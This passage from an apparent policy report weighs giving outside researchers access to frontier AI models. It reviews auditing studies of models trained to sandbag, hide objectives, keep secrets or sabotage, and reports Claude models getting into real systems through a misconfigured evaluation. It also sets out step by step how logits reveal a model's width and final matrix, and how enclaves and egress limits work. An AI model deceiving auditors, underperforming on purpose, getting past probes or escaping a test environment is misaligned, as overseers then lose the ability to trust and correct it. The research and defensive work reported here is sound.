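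The game also can't separate the value of access to internals from the value of access to training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents replayed the game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability and data search were both key to winning.

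Even the interpretability work in the original game depended partly on training data, because Anthropic had trained its sparse autoencoder on the invented documents. The replication used an off-the-shelf autoencoder and found one feature that became active when the model exploited many different biases. But the researchers already knew the model's hidden objective, and they ranked the features using prompts from its training set. They were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

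### Deliberate underperformance

The UK's AISI ran a better test of internals in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), because its auditors had the weights but no training data. The paper studies sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by performing badly on tests.

The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, but Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

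For its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read the models' activations but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and it judged Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The team had relied mainly on transcripts and on prompts that might raise a model's scores. Its deception probes flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The probes also fired on double negatives, and the team had no clean way to correct for this.

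In another 80 person-hours, the team could also fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question, reasoning that a model that improved greatly after one example probably already had the ability. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one harmless model, but the team now missed Oak, so it finished with two out of five. The team didn't have time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The method can also cause false alarms, since one harmless model gained 10 points on a science exam.

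The most useful technique in these games was fine-tuning, which a company can offer through an API without exposing the model's activations. The games were too small to give reliable detection rates, and the red team built its models to fool auditors. In an easier practice round, using only transcripts and prompts, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, suspected the other, and raised no false alarms.

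### A benchmark of 56 models

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. AuditBench's 56 models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit them. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examines each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeds if any of them is right.

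With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which didn't use internals, raised this to 58.0%. It has a second AI write many openings, which the model continues as plain text with no user or assistant turns. Two similar tools, which made the model write users' messages or continue a reply someone else had started, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

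| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to admit it | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | From examples of concealment | 6.7 points better |
| From example conversations | From examples of concealment | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | From examples of concealment and penalties for confession | 3.5 points worse |
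| From example conversations | From examples of concealment and penalties for confession | 3.8 points worse |

Some individual results were better than these averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this test, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. However, the investigator found it in 15 runs with each of two of the black-box tools.

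White-box tools can also mislead. The investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3% when it could steer a model towards honesty, because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have. In other cases the tool found the right evidence but the investigator misread it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, which a better investigator might have caught.

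### When outputs are enough

Black-box methods work well when a model misbehaves openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours by reading transcripts from automated tests, without needing access to activations. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts.

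Black-box auditing can fail completely when the behaviour is rare and specific. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly served a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors who knew those conditions but not whom the model served detected none of the models with any of five black-box techniques.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much white-box tools add when a model's own explanations are no help. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some weren't trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

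Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *D* is the set of observed decisions, *V* is the model's explanation, *W* is the tool's output, and *Y* is the model's decision in a new case *X*. Acc is the highest accuracy achievable with the evidence in brackets. *I* measures how much information the tool's output adds about *Y* beyond everything else the auditor has. If the tool only repeats what is already in the transcript, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve even a perfect auditor's accuracy.

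When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients showed which facts affected the model's decision, while sparse autoencoders mostly showed which facts it had received and gave no reliable benefit.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word. White-box tools did better than a simple baseline based on the models' inputs and outputs, but worse than the black-box attacks. A model could refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations often contained no trace of it. An investigator who can read activations still has to find a prompt that makes the model use what it is hiding.

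### Planted and natural behaviour

One weakness of all the tests so far is that researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training. Cywiński and colleagues saw a similar problem when one of their training methods biased a model's activations towards its secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically good.

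Small differences between planted flaws also affect whether white-box tools help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests on medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped auditors find a racial bias, but steering made auditors worse at finding an age bias.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd things that models already did, rather than planting behaviour in them. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed its two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30. An automated investigator found thousands of such behaviours and tested what changed them.

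The researchers then asked a second AI to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. This predictor could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (the kind of tool Anthropic used to look for unspoken awareness of tests). None of the three tools improved its predictions on either of the two main models, although all three had helped in games with planted behaviours. Using other companies' models as the predictor made no difference.

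The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal claim only 0.6% of the time. The study excluded steering and activation patching, which can test causes directly, because they could have revealed the answer. It also measured prediction, not the detection of deception. Even so, it is the best evidence here that success with planted flaws may not carry over to real ones.

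### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies might be more willing to give auditors extra queries than access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues tested whether extra queries can replace that access. They write an auditor's level of access (*ℓ*), number of queries (*n*) and computing power (*p*) as *r* = (*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), using the size of the auditor's probe as a proxy for computing power.

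For each combination of access level and amount of data, researchers train probes on examples with known answers and record the best score, *P*(*r*). They draw contour lines through combinations with equal scores. If a line includes both high access with little data and low access with plenty of data, an auditor can trade access for data, or data for access.

The method assumes that a trained probe can stand in for an auditor and that researchers have suitable examples with known answers. It also fixes the number of queries in advance, whereas a human auditor can choose each question based on the last answer. *P*(*r*) is therefore a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources.

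The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Because the gap depends only on outputs, more queries helped much more than deeper access. In the second task, a company secretly answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, and no amount of data or computing power made up for the missing access. Both tasks used small classifiers built for the study.

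The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The table gives average scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor looking for a known kind of lie might need to see only one layer. But the amount of data needed to replace a layer varied between models. On Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and additional data could make up for having no access to hidden layers.

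These figures may exaggerate the value of access. The models lied because they were instructed to in a system prompt. Although the probe couldn't read that prompt, the model's activations may have carried traces of it, so the probe may have learned partly to detect an instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues also tested probes on other kinds of lies. For probes with full access and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often made results on these other lies worse.

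They recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This is sensible, but regulators can't yet tell how much of each to require for a frontier model, because the study covered only three tasks and the right amounts differed even between similar language models.

### Whether the tools justify the risk

A sceptic can argue from these results against opening frontier models, because access creates a risk of theft and the tools that depend on it often add little. Sparse autoencoders have done particularly badly. They helped little in AuditBench, did not help reliably in *Pando* and did not help at all on natural behaviours.

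Taylor and colleagues tried autoencoders on Cedar and Oak after the sandbagging game, when they already knew the answers, and still disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped. On the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. A company could easily dispute an accusation based on such evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability published in November, also concludes that current tools give AI investigators no clear gains.

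Supporters of access answer that black-box methods have limits that better prompting can't remove. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes a model it trained to judge whether responses were dangerous. The model was usually accurate, but it rated its own instructions for biological attacks as safe. If an auditor used one copy of such a model to check another, the results would be misleading. FAR.AI argues that white-box methods could use information encoded in a model that doesn't appear in its outputs, and that these methods need much more research.

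One of FAR.AI's other examples is less convincing. FAR.AI trained a model to put the word "incidentally" into its physics answers and to deny having a hidden goal. Questioning the model about its goals didn't reveal the habit, but someone who read enough of its physics answers might have noticed it.

Supporters can also reply that methods improve only when researchers try them on frontier models. This is partly true. Sheshadri and colleagues had to refine their white-box tools repeatedly before an investigator could use the output, and tools that helped on easier models often hurt on harder ones. Nobody could show that a method works on frontier models if companies required that proof before letting anyone try it on them.

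But most of the disappointing results come from open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, on which researchers can already run any experiment they like. A tool that adds nothing on those models needs more work on them before it justifies much risk on frontier models. The best candidates for frontier trials are methods that have already worked on natural behaviour in open models and that target problems open models may not have.

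In tests so far, fine-tuning and greater control over prompts have helped auditors considerably, and companies can offer both without revealing activations. Access to a single hidden layer can help detect a familiar kind of lie. Gradients gave a small but consistent advantage when models didn't explain themselves truthfully. The case for opening every layer depends much more on what interpretability might achieve later than on these results.

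## Whether internals can be studied without leaking the model

A small benefit from internal access may still be worth having if the risk is smaller. Companies' main objection is that the model could leak, but this covers several dangers that call for different safeguards:

- *Theft*: someone copies the weights and can run the model.
- *Reconstruction*: someone works out part of the model from what an interface returns, without ever holding the weights.
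- *Exposure of trade secrets*: someone learns how the company built the model and tells a rival.
- *Tampering*: someone changes the model or its safeguards, perhaps adding a hidden trigger.
- *Leakage of the researchers' tests*: the company sees the prompts or probes and trains its model to pass, deliberately or not.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). Under structured access, researchers never hold a copy to pass on. A company can also limit tampering by giving researchers a separate copy of the model on its own servers and deleting it afterwards.

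### RUSI's ratings of the risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A rating of "high" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of their matrix, with a dash where they list no risk.

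| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstructing capabilities | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | — | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | — | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | — | High | Medium |
| Training data | — | High | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples come from ordinary cybercrime rather than outside evaluations.

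The matrix combines reading weights and reading activations in one row. The "high" rating for theft is based mainly on the risk of someone copying the weights directly, which a researcher who can only request activations can't do. A company that cited this rating to refuse a probe experiment would be using evidence about a different kind of access.

Ordinary queries carry a "medium" risk of theft because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called *distillation*. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). Companies already accept some of this risk when they let customers query their models. The added risk from giving researchers access to internals depends on how much more someone can learn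 from logits and activations than from answers alone.

### Why rich outputs reveal structure

A transformer's final matrix turns a list of activations into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's *hidden width*. If the width is 10,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, then for each prompt, 10,000 numbers determine all 100,000 logits. Most of the logits are therefore redundant, and the pattern of redundancy reveals the width.

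A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens shows how logits can reveal a model's width. Its two activations are *a* and *b*, and its logits are *a* for "Paris", *b* for "Rome" and −*a* − *b* for "spoon". One prompt might give 5, 2 and −7, and another 1, 6 and −7. An outsider who collects enough of these will notice that the three logits always add up to zero. Any two determine the third, so the model must be computing only two independent numbers. If each set of logits is plotted as a point in three dimensions, all the points lie on a plane.

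The same method works on a full-sized model:

1. The attacker sends more prompts than the suspected width, say 12,000, and records all the logits for each.
2. The attacker counts how many of these lists are independent, meaning that they can't be made by adding up multiples of the others. The count stops at 10,000 however many prompts the attacker sends, so the width is 10,000.
3. The independent lists span the same space as the columns of the final matrix, which gives the attacker a scrambled version of that matrix.

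The logits are *L* = *WH*, where *W* is the final matrix and each column of *H* holds the activations for one prompt. For any invertible matrix *A*, *L* also equals (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*H*). The attacker can therefore find *WA* but can't determine *A* from the logits alone.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to this kind of scrambling, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but let customers raise the logit of any token. By raising the logits of a few tokens at a time, the researchers could work out the logits for the whole vocabulary.

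OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. As one defence, the paper suggests stopping customers from raising logits and viewing probabilities in the same request. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers also found slower versions that don't need probabilities.

The attack recovers very little of a large model. A final matrix of 100,000 by 10,000 holds a billion weights, or 0.1% of a model with a trillion, and nobody can run a model with only that part. The model's width may still be a trade secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that legal agreements could manage this risk when evaluators receive logits. They also think software might be able to detect the systematic prompts that such an attack needs.

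### Volume and information

Activations can reveal more than logits because they come from every layer. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte. If a researcher saves 10,000 two-byte activations from each layer, every token produces 2 megabytes of activations. At that rate, 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few novels, produce as much data as the model contains.

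| What the researcher takes away for 500,000 tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 1 TB |
| Activations from one layer | 10 gigabytes (GB) |
| One two-byte probe score per token | 1 MB |
| One average score | 2 bytes |

A terabyte of activations is not a copy of the model's weights, and how much it reveals about them depends on what the researcher saved. For example, a researcher who ran the same one-token prompt 500,000 times, saving 2 MB each time, would collect a terabyte but learn nothing new after the first run.

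A much smaller set of activations can reveal a lot. Suppose a matrix in the model has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so its weights take up 100 MB. An attacker who saves the numbers that enter and leave this matrix for 10,000 suitably varied tokens, which take up only 400 MB, can solve for every weight, apart from rounding errors. Some secrets take up even less space. For example, a hidden width of 10,000 can be stored in two bytes.

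*Egress control*, which limits what may leave a secure research environment, can't rely on size limits alone. But a size limit protects against theft of the whole model. Even if a malicious researcher hid pieces of the weights in the results, copying 1 TB at 1 MB per experiment would take a million experiments.

Returning results instead of raw activations also makes it possible to check what researchers receive. Nobody can read a terabyte of activations, but software can confirm that a results file contains one score per token, each between 0 and 1 and rounded to two decimal places. A person can then read a short table of averages and ask what each one is for.

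The operator also has to track the total each researcher has received. A probe can simply read out one activation, so 10,000 probes that each look harmless would together export a whole layer. Some methods also produce large results. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features for a single layer would take up about 4 GB and describe that layer in detail, so it would probably have to stay on the company's servers, with the researcher receiving only the scores and passages needed to interpret each feature.

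### Interfaces, secure rooms and reviewed results

The simplest way to keep the weights with the company is a remote interface, which could accept experiments in a form such as NNsight's intervention graphs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access because researchers can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. Since such a process could print the weights, the company has to restrict either the operations researchers can use or the results they can receive.

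Ordinary security measures help too. Charnock and colleagues recommend records of who connected and what they did, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what each person needs. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and checking the evaluators' own security before giving them access. A small university group might struggle to pass that check without help.

A secure room on the company's premises protects against attackers who steal a researcher's password from afar. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use escorts, staff screening and reading rooms. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to embed evaluators, so on-site evaluation is feasible for at least a few chosen people. But a secure room can't stop visitors from remembering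 what they saw, and a trade secret may be short enough to memorise.

For decades, statistical agencies have had researchers work in secure rooms and have reviewed their results before release. The US Census Bureau opened its first research data centre in Boston in 1994, to let outside researchers study confidential records on people and businesses. Researchers propose a project, pass a background check and swear to protect the data. They work in a secure room while the data stay on the Bureau's servers, and they can't take out any results, even a table, until staff have checked that the results don't identify anyone.

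The Bureau's reviewers also have to consider what results reveal in combination. If one table gives total sales for five firms and another gives the total for four of them, anyone can subtract to find the fifth firm's sales. Probe scores can also reveal more together than they do separately. While statistical agencies have well-tested rules for this problem, such as refusing to release totals based on too few firms, AI companies have no accepted rule for how many scores reveal too much about a layer.

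The reviewers' interests also differ. A statistical agency has little reason to hide a finding about wages, while an AI company may have good reason to hide a finding about its own model. The example of research data centres therefore supports reviewing results before release, but not letting the company under study do the review.

### Mutual privacy

Interfaces and rooms run by the company don't protect the researchers' tests. Bucknall and colleagues call the need to protect both sides *mutual privacy*. A mutual privacy problem exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need activations that the company wants to protect, while the company wants to watch the evaluator's work to make sure nobody is stealing anything.

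An evaluator might want to keep its tests secret from the company being tested. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the car ran. Volkswagen could do this because it knew exactly how the test worked. An AI company wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing its model.

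Companies can promise not to store evaluators' prompts, but evaluators may have no way to check. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Interpretability researchers have a similar concern, because the company can learn from a probe what they suspect and where in the model they are looking. It could then train its model to get past that probe without fixing the problem.

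Keeping evaluators' methods secret from the company can also limit what an evaluation finds. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the group's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the company could give evaluators more access and information instead. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they would be more independent.

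### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
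2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads, then signs the list.
4. The company and the evaluator each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run. Ideally, they can rebuild that software from public code and get the same fingerprints.
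5. If everything matches, the company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the code that both sides approved and releases the agreed results. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

The method assumes that the software has no serious flaws and that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. Each side may also want to hide some of its code, which makes approval harder. Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

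*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the first trial with a frontier company, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and AISI supplied questions from a public biology dataset, so the trial involved no secrets. Anthropic could see AISI's code but not its questions. The evaluation ran in less than two hours and, according to Trask and colleagues, used only five rows of the dataset. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluation revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

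In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a trial in which they put Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on a single processor and tested it with private prompts. The auditing organisation AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

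The trial showed that a company will put a commercial model in an enclave with an outsider's secret test, but the trial's privacy guarantees were weaker than the design was meant to provide. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and supplied the service that verified the enclave. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that nobody could inspect or restrict all of the code.

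The evaluators also studied only the model's outputs. Testing internals in an enclave would require someone to check that the results didn't reveal too much about the model. If the company did the checking, it would see the researchers' work again. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides, though companies would have to give up some control. Automatic limits on results could do some of the checking.

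### A design for studying internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, combines these ideas into a design for studying a closed model's internals. It has three parts:

- Confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, protects the model and the evaluation while they run.
- An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators analytical signals from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters.
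- An egress pipeline limits how much anyone could extract from the results.

A team looking for signs of deception might send a probe through such an interface, have it run on the activations inside the enclave, and receive only the scores. The paper also describes three ways to set up the system, which differ in whom each side must trust.

Only the first part exists. The paper calls confidential computing "production-ready" but says that the interface still needs to be built and tested, and it recommends a limited pilot. Even the first part needs more work for the largest models. The terabyte model in the example above would need at least 13 processors like those Google used, with 80 GB of memory each. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as a next step.

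*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. For probes and other methods that produce small outputs, the remaining work looks more like engineering and negotiation than basic research. It is less clear how to set safe limits for methods that need rich outputs, or when someone could combine many researchers' results.

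### What the safeguards cost researchers

| Safeguard | Speed | Flexibility | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Fast once the researcher has an account | Only the operations the company allows | Good if the company keeps the same model version available |
| Secure room | Slow, because of vetting and travel | Potentially wide, though the company may ban outside tools and notes | Poor, since other teams need permission to enter |
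| Reviewed results | Each result waits for a reviewer | Hard to follow up an unexpected finding quickly | Good if researchers can publish their code and results |
| Secure enclave | Slow to set up, then close to normal speed | Both sides must approve the code before it runs | A signed record shows what software ran, but the company must supply the model again |
| Instrumented design | Unknown | Limited to the signals the interface offers | Unknown, though a standard interface should help |

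Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. They cite an estimate from the chip maker NVIDIA that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once.

The loss of flexibility matters more to interpretability researchers than to evaluators with a fixed set of questions. In the sandbagging game, for instance, AISI's team found that its deception probes also responded to double negatives. A researcher who received only an average score per model would probably have missed this. Scores for each token, shown next to the text, would reveal the pattern, and scores for 500,000 tokens would still take up only a megabyte. Returning only averages would protect the model slightly better but make misleading results much harder to catch.

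Whatever the safeguard, other teams can't reproduce a result once the company has retired the model, unless the company keeps a copy for them to use. It could do this at little cost while nobody is using the copy.

### The developers' present security

How much risk outside researchers add depends on how secure the companies already are. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers backed by a state.

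Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had said something similar in its August risk report, describing sophisticated insiders and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards and saying that no frontier developer was secure enough for models as capable as its own.

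Other incidents also suggest weak defences. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw at OpenAI let outsiders move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

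A government that can already break into a company gains little by posing as a researcher, especially one who receives only probe scores, so vulnerability to such governments isn't by itself a reason to exclude researchers. The added risk comes mainly from attackers the company can otherwise keep out, such as criminals and less capable rivals. Researchers' access should therefore be at least as hard to abuse as the company's other systems. A results-only interface with strict limits could meet that standard, but handing over weights or bulk activations probably couldn't.

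Outsiders have caused security failures. In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the gap only through an outside tip and closed it the same day.

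Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a third-party evaluation environment. The models were running without cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Nobody stole weights in either case. In the first, contractors misused a capable model, and in the second, models acted outside their test environment. Companies can reduce both dangers by keeping a model's safeguards on unless the research requires otherwise, and by cutting research systems off from the internet. Most experiments with probes need neither an unrestricted model nor an internet connection.

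## Voluntary researcher access at social-media companies

Technical safeguards limit what a researcher could leak, but a company can still withdraw access. AI companies' access schemes are too new to show whether companies will keep them going, but social-media companies have a much longer record. They have offered academics free data feeds, an independent go-between, joint experiments on live users and secure online workspaces. For most of that time this access was voluntary, before the EU's Digital Services Act gave some researchers a legal right to data.

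### An independent intermediary

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Days later, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily began working with Facebook on a way for academics to study its data safely.

King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, write that a company's employees and consultants can see everything but need permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data. They proposed giving full access and the freedom to publish to different people. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, get full access to the company's data, systems and staff, and give up the right to publish from it. A larger group would apply for particular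 datasets through peer review and publish without the company's approval. The senior academics would choose the projects and vouch for the data. If the company broke the agreement, the senior academics would have to say so publicly, without asking its permission.

King and Persily founded Social Science One to run the scheme. Eight foundations with different political leanings paid for the research, so that Facebook's money couldn't influence it. Facebook agreed that it would have no right to review or approve findings before publication (Facebook, 2018).

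The first dataset was to cover links that people shared on Facebook and the kinds of users who saw and clicked on them. In August 2019, the 83 scholars who had won grants had only part of the data. The funders gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver the rest (Nelson, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, 2019). Facebook missed the deadline, and the funders, including the Hewlett Foundation, decided not to extend their support. In December, Social Science One's co-chairs and European advisers said that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access" (Social Science One, *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*, 2019).

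Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers summarising activity around 38 million links. *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* (Nayak, 2020) announced that 60 researchers at 30 universities would receive it. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty.

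They spent most of that time negotiating over privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Social Science One, the intermediary, protected researchers' independence. Facebook took no part in choosing them and never asked to approve a paper. But Social Science One couldn't make Facebook deliver anything. Its strongest sanction was a public complaint, which was also Apollo Research's only recourse in its dispute with OpenAI. King and Persily concluded that governments should require companies to share data and give them legal protection when they do.

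### What the privacy measures did to the data

Facebook altered the dataset in two ways before releasing it. The first was *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's actions are in them. In the standard definition, a procedure *M* is private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data and any set of results *S*,

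Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In differential privacy, a small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Facebook used a version of differential privacy and added noise to its counts of views, clicks and shares.

Noise of this kind mostly cancels out when a researcher adds up many rows, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether links with more views also attract more angry reactions. With noisy view counts, the estimated slope will on average be close to

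β × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + σ²)

where β is the true slope, Var(*X*) is the variance of the true view counts and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the researcher finds half the true effect. In analyses with several variables, noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed corrections for these errors, which work because researchers know how much noise Facebook added. The corrected estimates are less precise, so small effects are harder to detect.

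The second alteration received less attention but did more damage. To keep private links out of the data, Facebook included only those that about 100 or more users had shared publicly. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, compared the result with a representative panel of American desktop users. People share fake news publicly more often than other links, so it was more likely to pass the threshold:

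| Type of page | Share of clicks from Facebook in the panel | Chance that the link was in Facebook's dataset | Share of clicks after removing the missing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% |
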